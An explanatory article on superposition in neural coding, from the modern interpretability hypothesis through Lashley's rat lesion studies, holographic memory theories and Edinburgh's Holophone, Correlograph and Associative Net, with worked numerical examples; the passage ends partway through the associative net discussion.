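# Many concepts per neuron: superposition from holographic brain models to distributed coding

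## One concept per unit, or many concepts per unit

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple elements that send signals to one another. A basic question about both is whether each face, word or memory has its own element or whether many of them share the same elements. Researchers have studied sharing since the 1960s, first with models of memory inspired by holograms and later with computer models of learning. More than one group has called this sharing superposition, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. In current AI research, the word usually refers to the claim that artificial networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, represent more properties of their input than they have neurons.

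### Units, weights and vectors

Models of neural networks reduce the neuron to a few numbers. Hinton (1989) describes them as many simple units joined by weighted connections, where each unit has an activity level that depends on the input from other units. The weight of a connection sets how strongly one unit affects another. A positive weight raises the receiving unit's activity and a negative weight lowers it. In the simplest models, each connection contributes the sending unit's activity times the weight, and the receiving unit adds these contributions. If three units with activities 1, 0 and 0.5 send signals over connections with weights 2, −3 and 4, the total input is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4.

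Models differ in what they do with that total. In many, the unit stays silent if the total is below a threshold. Modern artificial networks often use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged.

One unit's activity at a given moment is a single number, so the activity of a group of units is a list of numbers, or a vector. Two units with activities 1 and 0 give the vector (1, 0), which can be drawn on paper as an arrow pointing one step to the right. A thousand units give an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space, which is impossible to picture but follows the same arithmetic.

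To measure how much two vectors overlap, one multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. This is the dot product:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The total input in the example above was the dot product of two vectors, the incoming activities and the weights. A unit whose weights match a pattern therefore measures how much of that pattern the current activity contains. This is the standard way to read one item out of a group of shared units.

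### Local codes and distributed representations

The most direct way to represent a set of things is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter. They grant that it is easy to understand, because the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge in it. In the brain, a local code implies something like a "grandmother cell", a neuron that stands for one's grandmother and nothing else. The alternative is a distributed representation, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit belongs to the patterns of many things.

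*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe to compare codes for colored shapes. Suppose there are four shapes and four colors. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination. A code with one unit for each color and one for each shape needs only eight, and every object switches on two of them. A dense code needs only four. It gives each of the sixteen objects an arbitrary on-off pattern, and four units have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns.

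The dense code uses fewer units but is less flexible. The sixteen-unit code can show a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a later unit can pick out any set of objects by having positive weights from their units. In the dense code, as Olah points out, a later unit generally cannot pick out even "everything red" with one weighted sum, because the red objects share no pattern that the weights could match.

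### Three meanings of superposition

Superposition can describe how memories are stored. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) model the trace of an event as a set of small changes to the connection weights, with the traces of separate events added together in the same weights. If one event raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.1, the weight ends up 0.2 higher, and nobody can tell from the 0.2 alone what the two contributions were. Recall can still work, because each trace covers many connections and a cue mainly brings out the changes that similar patterns left behind. Memories held this way, in what is called superposed storage, need not be active. Hinton and colleagues stress that an inactive pattern exists nowhere in such a network, which has only the weights from which to re-create it. When a cue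 for one memory also brings out part of another, the resulting error is called interference, or crosstalk. In the simplest models, its size is proportional to the dot product between the two cues, so orthogonal cues cause none.

In superimposed activity, by contrast, several patterns are active in the same units at the same moment. With four on-off units, the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) together switch on all four, and so do (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). A later stage cannot determine from the four active units alone which pair was present. This ambiguity does not depend on how many memories the weights hold. The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg named this kind of fusion the "superposition catastrophe". His 1995 review, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, presents it as the reason a brain needs some way to mark which active features belong together, a difficulty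 known as the binding problem.

The modern sense is geometric. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and the network represents it as a direction in the space of its units' activity. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Any further features must have directions that overlap with some of the others, and a read-out of one feature then picks up a little of its neighbors. That too is interference, though its source is now the overlap between directions and not a mixture of memories in the weights. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this research, add a condition: the features must also be recoverable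 to a stated accuracy. Otherwise one could draw any number of arrows in a plane and call them features. (The survey sets aside several unrelated uses of the word, among them the one in quantum physics.)

A layer can be in superposition in this sense even when only one of its features, or none, is active. Two units of a local code can also be active together without sharing anything.

Superposition in the modern sense is also easy to confuse with polysemanticity, which means that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose two units represent two concepts by the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each unit responds to both concepts, so both units are polysemantic and the representation is distributed. But this is a local code rotated by 45 degrees, not superposition, because there are no more concepts than dimensions. The dot product of the two directions is zero, so read-out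 is free of error. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues at length that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation of it. The superposition hypothesis holds that trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and that this explains many of their polysemantic neurons. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

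### Three concepts in two units

The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colors. Two units have to represent red, green and blue, and each color gets a direction 120 degrees away from the other two:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither unit represents a single color. The first has an activity of 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, where a negative value means activity below a resting level. The second stays at its resting level for red and responds in opposite ways to green and blue. When several colors are present, their vectors add. The dot product of the current activity with a color's direction gives the reading for that color, and a threshold at zero replaces negative readings with zero.

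| Active colors | Activity of the two units | Readings for red, green, blue | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, and green at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With red alone, the reading for red is exactly right and the other two are wrong by −0.5. This error is interference, and the threshold removes all of it only because the overlaps are negative. If red and green were on the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), with blue halfway between them, red alone would produce a reading of +0.71 for blue, and a threshold at zero would let it through. Five evenly spaced directions in the plane have the same problem. Neighbors overlap by +0.31, so the threshold has to rise to at least that level, which also cuts into the correct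 readings.

Two active colors interfere with each other's readings. When red and green are both at full strength, each adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 0.5 from the other's, so both read 0.5. Thresholding still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. Unequal strengths can cause larger errors. With red at strength *r* and green at strength *g*, the reading for green is *g* − *r*/2, so green disappears once it is less than half as strong as red. The two units still hold the information, but this read-out fails to recover it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that as long as no more than two colors are present, the two numbers determine the color uniquely, and a more elaborate decoder could recover both strengths exactly. How many features a layer can hold therefore depends on how they are read, and Shi and colleagues organize the theory of the subject around that dependence.

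When all three colors are active at full strength, their vectors cancel, so white produces the same activity as darkness and no decoder can tell them apart. More generally, adding an equal amount of all three colors changes nothing. A dark red with one third of the full red and no green or blue is encoded by the same two numbers as a salmon with full red and two thirds of green and blue. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because two numbers cannot encode three independent ones, but the designer of a code can choose which combinations to give up. Elhage and colleagues argue that if all features are equally important and equally rare, the best combination to give up is the one in which every feature is active at once, because it hardly ever occurs.

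If the three colors are each active half the time, independently of one another, two or more are active together half the time, and all three one time in eight. If each is active only one time in twenty, two or more are active together less than one time in a hundred, and all three one time in 8,000. Features that are mostly inactive are called sparse. The directions overlap by the same amount in both cases, but the overlap seldom does any harm when the features are sparse.

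Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for directions to spread apart. The largest overlap in any set of directions, ignoring its sign, cannot fall below a certain minimum. For three directions in two dimensions, that minimum is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. For 2,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it is only about 0.02. Directions chosen at random in such a space typically overlap by about 0.03, but these small overlaps add up. With fifty other features active at full strength, the combined interference is typically around 0.2, and with five hundred it is around 0.7, nearly as large as the signal. So even in a large network, concepts can share units with little interference only if few of them are active together.

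Elhage and colleagues relate feature superposition to earlier work, including distributed codes in neuroscience and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. The historical question is which earlier models already represented more concepts than they had dimensions and relied on sparsity to read them out, and which shared little more than the word "superposition" with the modern hypothesis.

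## Brain damage, cell assemblies and the hologram as a model of memory

In the 1920s many psychologists thought that learning a habit meant opening a path through the brain from the sense organs to the muscles. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, the psychologist Karl Lashley (1930) compared this theory to a telephone system, in which only certain wires can connect two instruments. If each habit has its own wires, cutting them should abolish the habit, and a cut elsewhere should leave it intact. Lashley tested this by training rats in mazes and destroying parts of their brains.

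### What the rats forgot

In his best-known experiments, which date from 1929, Lashley trained rats to run mazes. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, quotes the procedure for one of the mazes. A rat ran the maze five times a day until it made ten runs in a row without an error. After a ten-day break it had to reach the same standard again, which showed how much it forgot without surgery. Lashley then destroyed part of its cortex, the outer layer of the brain, waited another ten days and retrained it for up to 150 runs. He compared the errors before and after the operation, and used slices of the brain to work out the extent of each lesion (the destroyed area).

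Lashley reported that a rat's loss of a maze habit depended on how much of its cortex he destroyed, and apparently not on where. Lesions of more than about 15 percent of the cortex impaired the habit for a complex maze, while the habit for a simpler one survived lesions of up to 50 percent. Location did matter for a rat's trained choice between a bright and a dark alley, which only damage to the visual area abolished. The visual area also mattered for the maze habit, but not because the rats needed to see. Blinding a trained rat left its maze habit intact, whereas destroying the visual area abolished the habit even in rats that had been blind when they learned it. Lashley concluded that memory was not a function of individual cells but "a property of the total mass of tissue".

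In a later, larger study, *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley trained 127 operated rats and 60 intact ones in mazes with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, all built to the same plan. Electrical contacts in the floor counted the errors, and whoever reconstructed the lesions did not know how the rats had performed. The operated rats had lost a fifth to a quarter of their cortex on average. Judged by errors, they needed 7 to 17 times as much practice as the intact rats. The correlation between lesion size and number of errors averaged 0.72.

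These rats, however, had learned the maze after the operation, so their errors measure how well a damaged brain learns, not where an intact brain had stored a memory. Lashley and Wiley also list earlier results, which give much weaker evidence about storage than about learning. In the 1929 experiments, lesion size had a correlation of 0.86 with performance when rats learned a maze with eight blind alleys after surgery. When they had learned it before surgery and had to remember it, the correlation was 0.51, and for a maze with one blind alley it was zero.

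The claim that place did not matter was weaker still. Lashley and Wiley conceded that the 1929 comparison of different areas had used few animals, and that its groups had differed from equality by 13 percent on average, which might have been a real difference. Thomas went back to the 1929 retention data and sorted the rats by both size and place of lesion. Five rats with lesions of only 9.7 to 11 percent made significantly more errors after surgery, and all five had damage in the parieto-occipital region, toward the back of the brain. Of thirteen others with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9 percent, the nine whose damage included parietal cortex got worse, while the four with little or no damage there did not get measurably worse. Groups of four and five rats are too small to settle much, and Thomas points out that five more rats with parieto-occipital lesions of just under 5 percent lost nothing,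 so size must have mattered as well. Still, the cortex was probably not as uniform as Lashley believed.

The maze may have been a poor choice. The textbook chapter *How are memories stored* points out that a rat can find its way by sight, smell, the feel of its own movements and a sense of direction. A rat that loses one kind of cue can therefore use the others. If the memory for each kind of cue is stored in its own part of the brain, a larger lesion will on average destroy more of these memories. Several memories in separate places would then look like one memory spread over the whole cortex.

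A memory can be spread across the cortex without sharing its cells with other memories. Suppose each habit had 1,000 cells of its own, scattered evenly over the cortex. Destroying any fifth of the cortex would remove about 200 of them and weaken every habit to the same degree. Lashley wrote that the cells for a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered", or that there might be no special cells at all, and lesion experiments could not distinguish these possibilities. He came closer to the question of sharing when he discussed patients who had lost language. They had trouble recalling all the words of some general kind, rather than losing particular words. But a lesion destroys many cells at once, so it might take out the separate cells of many words together.

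By 1950 Lashley had narrowed the claim and, according to the review *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), held that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex. He had no mechanism to explain this. The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* quotes his remark that the evidence sometimes made him feel that "learning is just not possible".

### Cells that belong to several assemblies

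Lashley considered, and later gave up, the idea that the brain holds each learned event as a pattern of vibrations. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, dates this idea to 1942, but Cavanagh, in *Two Classes of Holographic Processes Realizable in the Neural Realm*, traces it to 1929. Willshaw objects to any account of memory as ongoing electrical activity, because people keep their memories through severe epileptic seizures, and cooling or anesthesia can nearly stop the brain's electrical activity without serious harm to memory. Whatever holds a memory must therefore outlast the activity that produced it.

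The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed such a lasting change in 1949. In Willshaw's account, Hebb wanted to reconcile the telephone-exchange theories with theories like Lashley's. He supposed that a synapse, the junction where one neuron excites another, grows stronger whenever both neurons are active at once. Cells that are often active together then form a cell assembly, a group that can keep a pattern of activity going. A cell can belong to more than one assembly and move from one to another. Unlike Lashley's experiments, Hebb's theory includes this sharing, so one cell helps to store several memories.

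A hypothetical network of 1,000 cells has room for 20 assemblies of 50 cells if no cells are shared. If each assembly instead takes 50 cells at random, the network can hold 100 assemblies, with each cell in about five of them. Any two assemblies then share two or three cells on average, few enough to keep them distinct. They share an even smaller fraction of their connections, because an assembly of 50 contains 1,225 pairs of cells and only about three of those pairs also appear in any other given assembly. Cells can thus serve several memories while most connections serve only one or two.

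Hebb described all this in words. Willshaw reports that when Nathaniel Rochester and colleagues simulated such networks on a computer in 1956, assemblies formed only if the network had inhibitory as well as excitatory synapses.

Also in 1956, R. L. Beurle worked out the mathematics of waves of activity travelling through a large mass of neuron-like cells. He treated the mass as continuous, as a physicist treats water. When a cell fired, its threshold dropped, so it fired more easily the next time. Passing waves therefore left a lasting record in the thresholds, and Beurle suggested how one wave might later call up another that had once accompanied it. Cavanagh describes this as a way to store interference patterns, the patterns that form where waves overlap. Optics already had a working device that stored interference patterns of light.

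### How a hologram stores a scene

A light wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (how far it is through its cycle) at every point. Photographic film responds only to intensity, the square of the amplitude, so an ordinary photograph loses the phase. Dennis Gabor invented holography in 1948 to record both amplitude and phase, and the laser made it practical in the early 1960s.

The method needs two coherent beams, meaning beams of the same frequency whose phases keep a fixed relation to each other. In the arrangement that Willshaw describes, a half-silvered mirror splits the light of one laser. One half passes through a transparency, say of a circle, and carries the scene to a photographic plate. The other half goes straight to the plate. Hong and Psaltis (1996), in *Dense holographic storage promises fast access*, call these the object beam and the reference beam. Where they meet,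 they interfere. (In optics, interference means only the adding of waves, not crosstalk between memories.)

Let *A* be the object wave and *B* the reference wave at one point of the plate. Each is a complex number whose size is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. A star marks the complex conjugate, which has the same size and the opposite angle, so that *BB\** is simply |*B*|², a number with no phase. The plate records the intensity of the sum:

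|A + B|² = |A|² + |B|² + AB* + A*B

The first two terms are the brightness of each beam alone. The other two are products of both waves and contain the phase. If both amplitudes are 1 and the phases differ by an angle φ, the intensity is 2 + 2 cos φ. It is 4 where the waves are in step, 2 where they are a quarter of a cycle apart and 0 where they are half a cycle apart. The plate still records only brightness, but the brightness now depends on the phase difference.

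After development, the plate lets more light through where more light fell on it. Someone now takes the transparency away and shines only the reference beam on the plate. The light that comes out is *B* times the recorded pattern:

B × |A + B|² = (|A|² + |B|²)B + |B|²A + A*B²

The middle term on the right, which comes from the product *AB\** on the plate, reconstructs the object wave. Multiplying by *B* cancels the phase of the reference and leaves *A*, the original object wave, scaled by a constant brightness. An observer who looks through the plate sees the circle where the transparency used to be. The first term is the reference beam passing through. The last is an unwanted wave, which Willshaw treats as noise. Cavanagh notes that it leaves in another direction if the beams meet at suitable angles. Illuminating the plate with *A* likewise reconstructs *B*, so the plate is an associative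 memory for the pair.

Each part of the plate holds information about the whole scene because every point of the scene sends light to every point of the plate. The value of *A* at one spot is a sum of contributions from the entire scene, and so is the product *AB\** recorded there. Half a plate therefore still reproduces the whole circle, with less fine detail. Lashley reported this kind of damage, in which the effect depends on the size of the loss and not on its location. Holograms lack this property if a lens focuses the scene sharply onto the plate, because each spot then receives light from only one part of the scene, and a scratch removes that part.

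Several scenes can share a plate if each has its own reference beam. One exposure adds *A₁B₁\** to the record and the next adds *A₂B₂\** in the same place. Shining *B₁* on the plate then gives

|B₁|²A₁ + A₂B₂*B₁ + other terms

The first scene is reconstructed clearly because the phases of its reference cancel everywhere. In the second term the phases do not cancel. If the two references came from clearly different directions, *B₂\*B₁* varies across the plate, and the second scene's light is scrambled or travels in a different direction. If the references were nearly the same, both scenes appear on top of each other. This is superposed storage in a plate instead of in connection weights, and the crosstalk depends on how similar the cues are.

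A thick block of light-sensitive material can store far more than a thin plate. Brady and Nero (2026), in *Dense Holographic Associative Memories*, give the limit as the volume divided by the cube of the wavelength. For green light, that is roughly eight trillion separate wave patterns in a cubic centimeter. Real materials fall well short of this limit. In the rewritable crystals that engineers have used, each new exposure partly erases the earlier ones, and each of *M* holograms sends light into its image with an efficiency that falls as 1/*M*². With 100 holograms in one crystal, each is a ten-thousandth as efficient as a single hologram would be.

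### Holograms as a theory of the brain

Willshaw credits the physicist Pieter van Heerden with being the first, in 1963, to compare holograms to distributed memory in the brain. Van Heerden noticed that storing light patterns in a solid resembled Beurle's proposal for nerve nets, where lowered thresholds corresponded to the exposed material. In both, a fragment of a stored pattern could recall the whole. He also saw that, for the comparison to hold, waves in the brain would have to keep exact phase relations, and he thought that this required a system of calibrating pulses.

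Karl Pribram, a neurosurgeon who had turned to research on the cortex, made the idea widely known. He proposed it in 1966 and introduced it to general readers in a 1969 *Scientific American* article, *The Neurophysiology of Remembering*, which suggested that memory may take the form of interference patterns like those of a hologram. According to Closer To Truth's *Pribram’s Holonomic Brain Theory*, the waves occur in networks of synapses and dendrites rather than in the firing of whole neurons. Dendrites are the branching fibers on which a neuron receives its input, and voltages in these networks rise and fall gradually. *The holographic hypothesis of memory structure in brain function and perception* (Pribram, Nuwer and Baron, 1973) applied the hypothesis to perception as well as memory.

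According to Cavanagh, the engineer Philip Westlake was the only early proponent of the holographic model to analyze the neural mechanisms in detail, which made his version the easiest to test. In a 1968 dissertation, Westlake rewrote the equations of optical holography for nerve pulses and looked for a neural counterpart to each quantity in them. The interval between a neuron's pulses would represent phase, and the height of the pulses would represent amplitude. Since a neuron's pulses are all about equally high, Westlake allowed that amplitude might have only two values, pulse or no pulse.

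### Could neurons keep the phase?

A hologram forms only if the two waves keep a fixed phase relation throughout the exposure. If φ drifts at random, cos φ averages to zero, the intensity averages to 2 at every point, and the plate turns an even gray with no trace of the scene. This condition is very hard for neurons to meet. A neuron that fires 50 times a second has a cycle of 20 milliseconds, so a delay of 10 milliseconds turns full reinforcement into full cancellation.

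According to Cavanagh, Beurle and Westlake both assumed that all the neurons involved fire at one frequency and in fixed phase. Cavanagh called these requirements "unattainably stringent". Physiologists already knew that neurons vary their firing rate to signal such things as the strength of a stimulus, which they could not do while keeping to a single frequency.

One of Pribram's own experiments is also evidence against large-scale waves. The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had explained perception by electric fields in the cortex. In a recollection on the Pari Center's website, Pribram describes causing small epileptic seizures in the visual cortex of monkeys. The seizures completely disrupted the normal electrical rhythms there, so he expected the monkeys to fail at telling fine horizontal lines from vertical ones, but they did as well as before. If a coherent wave across the visual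 cortex had carried the picture, the seizures should have destroyed it. Much finer patterns in the dendrites could have survived, but the recordings gave no evidence for those either.

Cavanagh thought he could save the storage scheme by giving up the waves. The connections between neurons are fixed, so two incoming patterns always meet at the same cells, and average firing rates can replace phase. In the simpler of the two codes he considered, each input either raises a neuron's rate by one step (+1) or lowers it by one (−1). Suppose the patterns *a* and *b* arrive together at four storage neurons, and each neuron's responsiveness changes in proportion to the square of its combined input, as the plate responds to the square of the combined wave.

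| Neuron | *a* | *b* | Combined input | Squared | Minus the average of 2 | Times *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

When *a* later arrives alone, the stored changes turn it into *b* at double strength, as shown in the last column. Recall depends only on the product of the two patterns, as it does on *AB\** in the optical case, and involves no frequency or phase. The biology remains doubtful, because this version requires a neuron pushed two steps below its resting rate to change exactly as much as one pushed two steps above it. Cavanagh conceded that nobody yet knew how neurons change when an animal learns. He also accepted that such a store could hold only a limited number of recordings, and used it as a model of short-term memory.

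### From a storage model to a picture of reality

Experiments could disprove the holographic model of storage. It predicts graded loss after damage and crosstalk between similar cues, and in its strict form it requires phase-locked activity. Pribram's later claims went well beyond this. *The Brain, Where Converging Realities Meet*, Images International's summary of a talk at Princeton, reports that he described a brain in which the whole is "enfolded in every part", under the title "Scientific and Spiritual Reality". The physicist David Bohm had suggested that without the lenses of our telescopes the universe would look like a hologram. CHISE's *Karl H. Pribram* reports that Pribram extended this idea to the lenses of the eye. He also drew on quantum mechanics and on neutral monism, the view that mind and matter are two forms of something that is neither.

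None of this follows from the storage model. An associative memory that multiplies and adds patterns would work the same way in any kind of universe, so finding that rats' memories are holographic would not be evidence about the cosmos. Closer To Truth likewise finds that neither the quantum theory nor the neutral monism follows simply from holographic coding, and that the theory does not establish why distributed processing should involve experience at all.

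Pribram acknowledged in *Nonlocality and Localization in the Primate Forebrain* (1983) that the theory was controversial from early on, and it never became a standard account of memory. The search for the memory trace followed Hebb's ideas instead. According to Le Moyne College's *Searching for the "Engram" and Finding It at UC-Irvine*, it has centered for decades on long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses through activity. Holographic memory survives mainly in engineering. Brady and Nero propose to build a holographic memory for machine vision, and state that they are not modeling the brain's visual system.

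Holography, which Westlake had argued was the only known way to store information in a truly distributed form, soon had alternatives. In 1968 the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved the principle from light to a bank of resonators, the Holophone, and in 1969 he, Willshaw and Peter Buneman described the Associative Net, a distributed memory made of simple on-off switches. Longuet-Higgins, Willshaw and Buneman (1970) wrote in their review, *Theories of associative recall*, that most of the developed models had "a certain family resemblance", whether or not they used waves.

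## From the Holophone to the Associative Net

Longuet-Higgins, Willshaw and Buneman worked on theories of associative memory at Edinburgh University between 1967 and 1972. In a later review of that work, Willshaw wrote that they wanted devices that store information nonlocally, preferably ones that could exist in nerve tissue. They started from the hologram and kept its storage principle without using waves.

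Willshaw's thesis distinguishes local from distributed stores. In a local store, each location "contributes to the storage of one and only one message". In a distributed store, "each location may be identified with more than one stored message". A location is a place that holds part of the record, which in a network is a connection. The definitions therefore concern superposed storage and don't cover whether each unit represents one thing or many.

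Ordinary computer memory is local. It can use nearly all of its space, but Willshaw pointed out that it copes badly with a slightly wrong address and survives damage only if it keeps several copies of everything. A distributed store might do better on both counts, but it would suffer from crosstalk. To find out how much capacity would be lost, the group measured a store's efficiency, which is the information one can recover from it divided by the most that the same parts could hold.

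### A memory made of resonators

The Holophone, which Longuet-Higgins described in 1968, is a counterpart of the hologram for signals that unfold in time, such as a tune. It has many resonators, each tuned to its own narrow band of frequencies. All of them receive the same input, and each feeds a common output through an amplifier with adjustable gain. At first the gains are equal, and a signal passes through unchanged.

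To record a signal, one measures how much energy each resonator transmits while the signal plays, and then turns up its amplifier in proportion. The gains now hold the signal's power spectrum, the amount of energy at each frequency. A second recording turns them up further, so that the gain at frequency *w* becomes

gain(w) = A + λ(|φ₁(w)|² + |φ₂(w)|² + …)

where *A* is the starting gain, λ is a constant and |φ₁(*w*)|² is the energy of the first signal at that frequency. The amplifiers do the work of the grains in a holographic plate. Each one holds something of every signal, so this is superposed storage.

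When someone plays part of a recorded signal into the Holophone, the rest comes out at the right tempo. Although the power spectrum stored in the Holophone contains no phases, and so no direct record of what came when, it is mathematically equivalent to the signal's autocorrelation, which compares the signal with shifted copies of itself. The output is a sum of copies of the recorded signal, one for every possible shift in time, each weighted by how well the cue matches the recording at that shift. An irregular signal matches only by chance at the wrong shifts, so the copy at the correct shift, where the match is perfect, is much louder than the others.

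Unfortunately there are many faint copies. Suppose a signal consists of *N* values, each +1 or −1 at random, and the cue contains *L* of them. The match at the correct shift is *L*. At each of the other *N* − 1 shifts it is a sum of *L* random signs, typically about √*L* in size. The squared signal is then *L*², the variance of the noise is (*N* − 1)*L*, and their ratio is

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ L/N

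With *R* recorded signals it falls to *L*/(*RN*). A cue is shorter than the signal it comes from, so the ratio stays below 1.

Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins checked this on a computer. With one signal of 801 values and a cue of 400, they measured a ratio of 0.51, against a predicted 0.50. With ten signals of 151 values each and a cue half as long as one signal, the ratio was about 0.04. At that ratio, reading off the sign of each recalled value would give the wrong sign roughly 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

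The Holophone is better at easier tasks. If a recording starts with a strong, sharp pulse, the pulse alone retrieves the rest with almost no noise, because a pulse matches itself at only one shift. The Holophone can also detect a known segment in a long signal. If the segment is recorded with a pulse right after it, the device outputs a pulse whenever the segment occurs.

The difference between detecting and reconstructing led to a dispute in *Nature* in January 1970. Van Heerden, the first to compare holograms with memory in the brain, objected that a hologram's signal-to-noise ratio is within a factor of two of the ideal. The Edinburgh group replied that this holds for finding a fragment in a large text. For reconstructing the rest of a random pattern, van Heerden's earlier result was the same as theirs, the size of the fragment divided by the size of the whole.

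The Holophone had further problems as a model of the brain. A ten-second signal requires resonators with a bandwidth of less than a tenth of a hertz and frequencies that do not drift, and nobody had shown that the brain contains such cells. The cue must also be played at the original tempo, whereas people recognize a tune at many speeds.

### Correlation without waves

Gabor, the inventor of holography, replied to Longuet-Higgins twice in 1968. In *Holographic Model of Temporal Recall*, Gabor (1968) proposed another model, which he considered a closer analogue of holography because it uses triple products of the signal, just as a hologram multiplies three waves. A few weeks later, in *Improved Holographic Model of Temporal Recall*, Gabor (1968) corrected a fault in his first model that the Holophone, which ran only forwards, did not have. Given a fragment of a sequence, the first model recalled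 the earlier parts as well as the later ones, whereas people who have learned something by rote can continue it easily but can hardly work backwards.

The Edinburgh group concluded more generally from these notes that any system that can compute correlations can imitate a hologram of this kind. Correlating two patterns means sliding one past the other and taking the dot product at each position, which requires no laser, resonators or fixed phases. In 1960, A. E. Roy had already described a similar memory that used delay lines to compare a signal with its own past, though without estimating its capacity.

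### Pinholes and a threshold

The group's own device, the Correlograph, began as an arrangement of black cards, a lamp and a lens. Card A has two pinholes and card B has three. Diffuse light passes through A, then through B, and the lens focuses it on a third card, C. The lens brings parallel rays together, so where a ray lands on C depends only on the difference between the positions of the two holes it came through. The two holes in A and three in B give six rays and, unless some rays are parallel, six spots. Someone then punches a hole in C at each spot.

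To recover A from B, one lights C from behind and puts a screen where A was. Light from C's six holes passes through B's three, making 18 rays. Six of them retrace the original paths, with three meeting at each of the two places where A had a hole. The other 12 land elsewhere.

For example, let A have holes at positions 0 and 5, and B at 1, 3 and 9. The spots on C fall at the differences 1, 3, 9, −4, −2 and 4. On the way back, a ray from a spot at *k* through a hole at *j* lands at *j* − *k*. Position 0 receives three rays (1 − 1, 3 − 3 and 9 − 9), and so does position 5 (1 + 4, 3 + 2 and 9 − 4). The other twelve rays each land at a different position. A detector with a threshold of three units of brightness responds only at 0 and 5, the pattern on card A. The Holophone has stray contributions of the same kind, but it has no threshold and passes them to the output.

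Further pairs of patterns are stored as additional holes in the same card C. Spots that fall on existing holes change nothing. As the holes accumulate, more stray rays get through, until a card with holes everywhere stores nothing. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins simulated a version with 256 positions and eight holes per pattern. With two pairs stored, every pattern retrieved its partner perfectly. A third pair brought the card to 136 holes. The first pair still worked, but recalling the other four patterns produced four false points in total. Storing any more pairs made the errors catastrophic.

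The Correlograph also recognizes displaced patterns. If card B moves a little to one side, the recalled pattern A moves by the same distance, because C records only differences in position. This would be useful for vision, but it is awkward to build from neurons. A connection that had learned to link input 3 with output 7 would also have to link input 4 with output 8, even if those two had never been active together. Francis Crick, the molecular biologist, pointed out this difficulty to the group, which solved it by giving every pair of positions its own storage place.

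### Crossing lines and switches

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, called the result an associative net. Parallel input lines cross parallel output lines, with a switch at every crossing. All the switches start off. To store a pair of patterns, one activates the lines of the input pattern and the lines of the output pattern together. Every switch where two active lines cross turns on and stays on.

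During recall, only the input pattern is active. Each active input line sends a signal through all of its switches that are turned on, and each output line counts the signals it receives. If the cue has three active lines, the threshold is three, so an output line fires only if it receives a signal from all three.

The group's example has eight lines in each direction and four stored pairs:

- input 1, 2, 3 with output 4, 6, 7
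- input 2, 5, 8 with output 1, 5, 7
- input 2, 4, 6 with output 2, 3, 6
- input 1, 3, 7 with output 3, 4, 8

Each pair calls for nine switches. Four of the 36 are duplicates, so 32 of the 64 switches end up on. Presenting the first input pattern gives these signals:

| | Out 1 | Out 2 | Out 3 | Out 4 | Out 5 | Out 6 | Out 7 | Out 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
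| From input 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Lines 4, 6 and 7 fire correctly, but line 3 also fires by mistake. The third pair had turned on line 3's switch with input 2, and the fourth pair had turned on its switches with inputs 1 and 3, so two unrelated memories together connected line 3 to all three inputs. The other three input patterns retrieve their partners without error.

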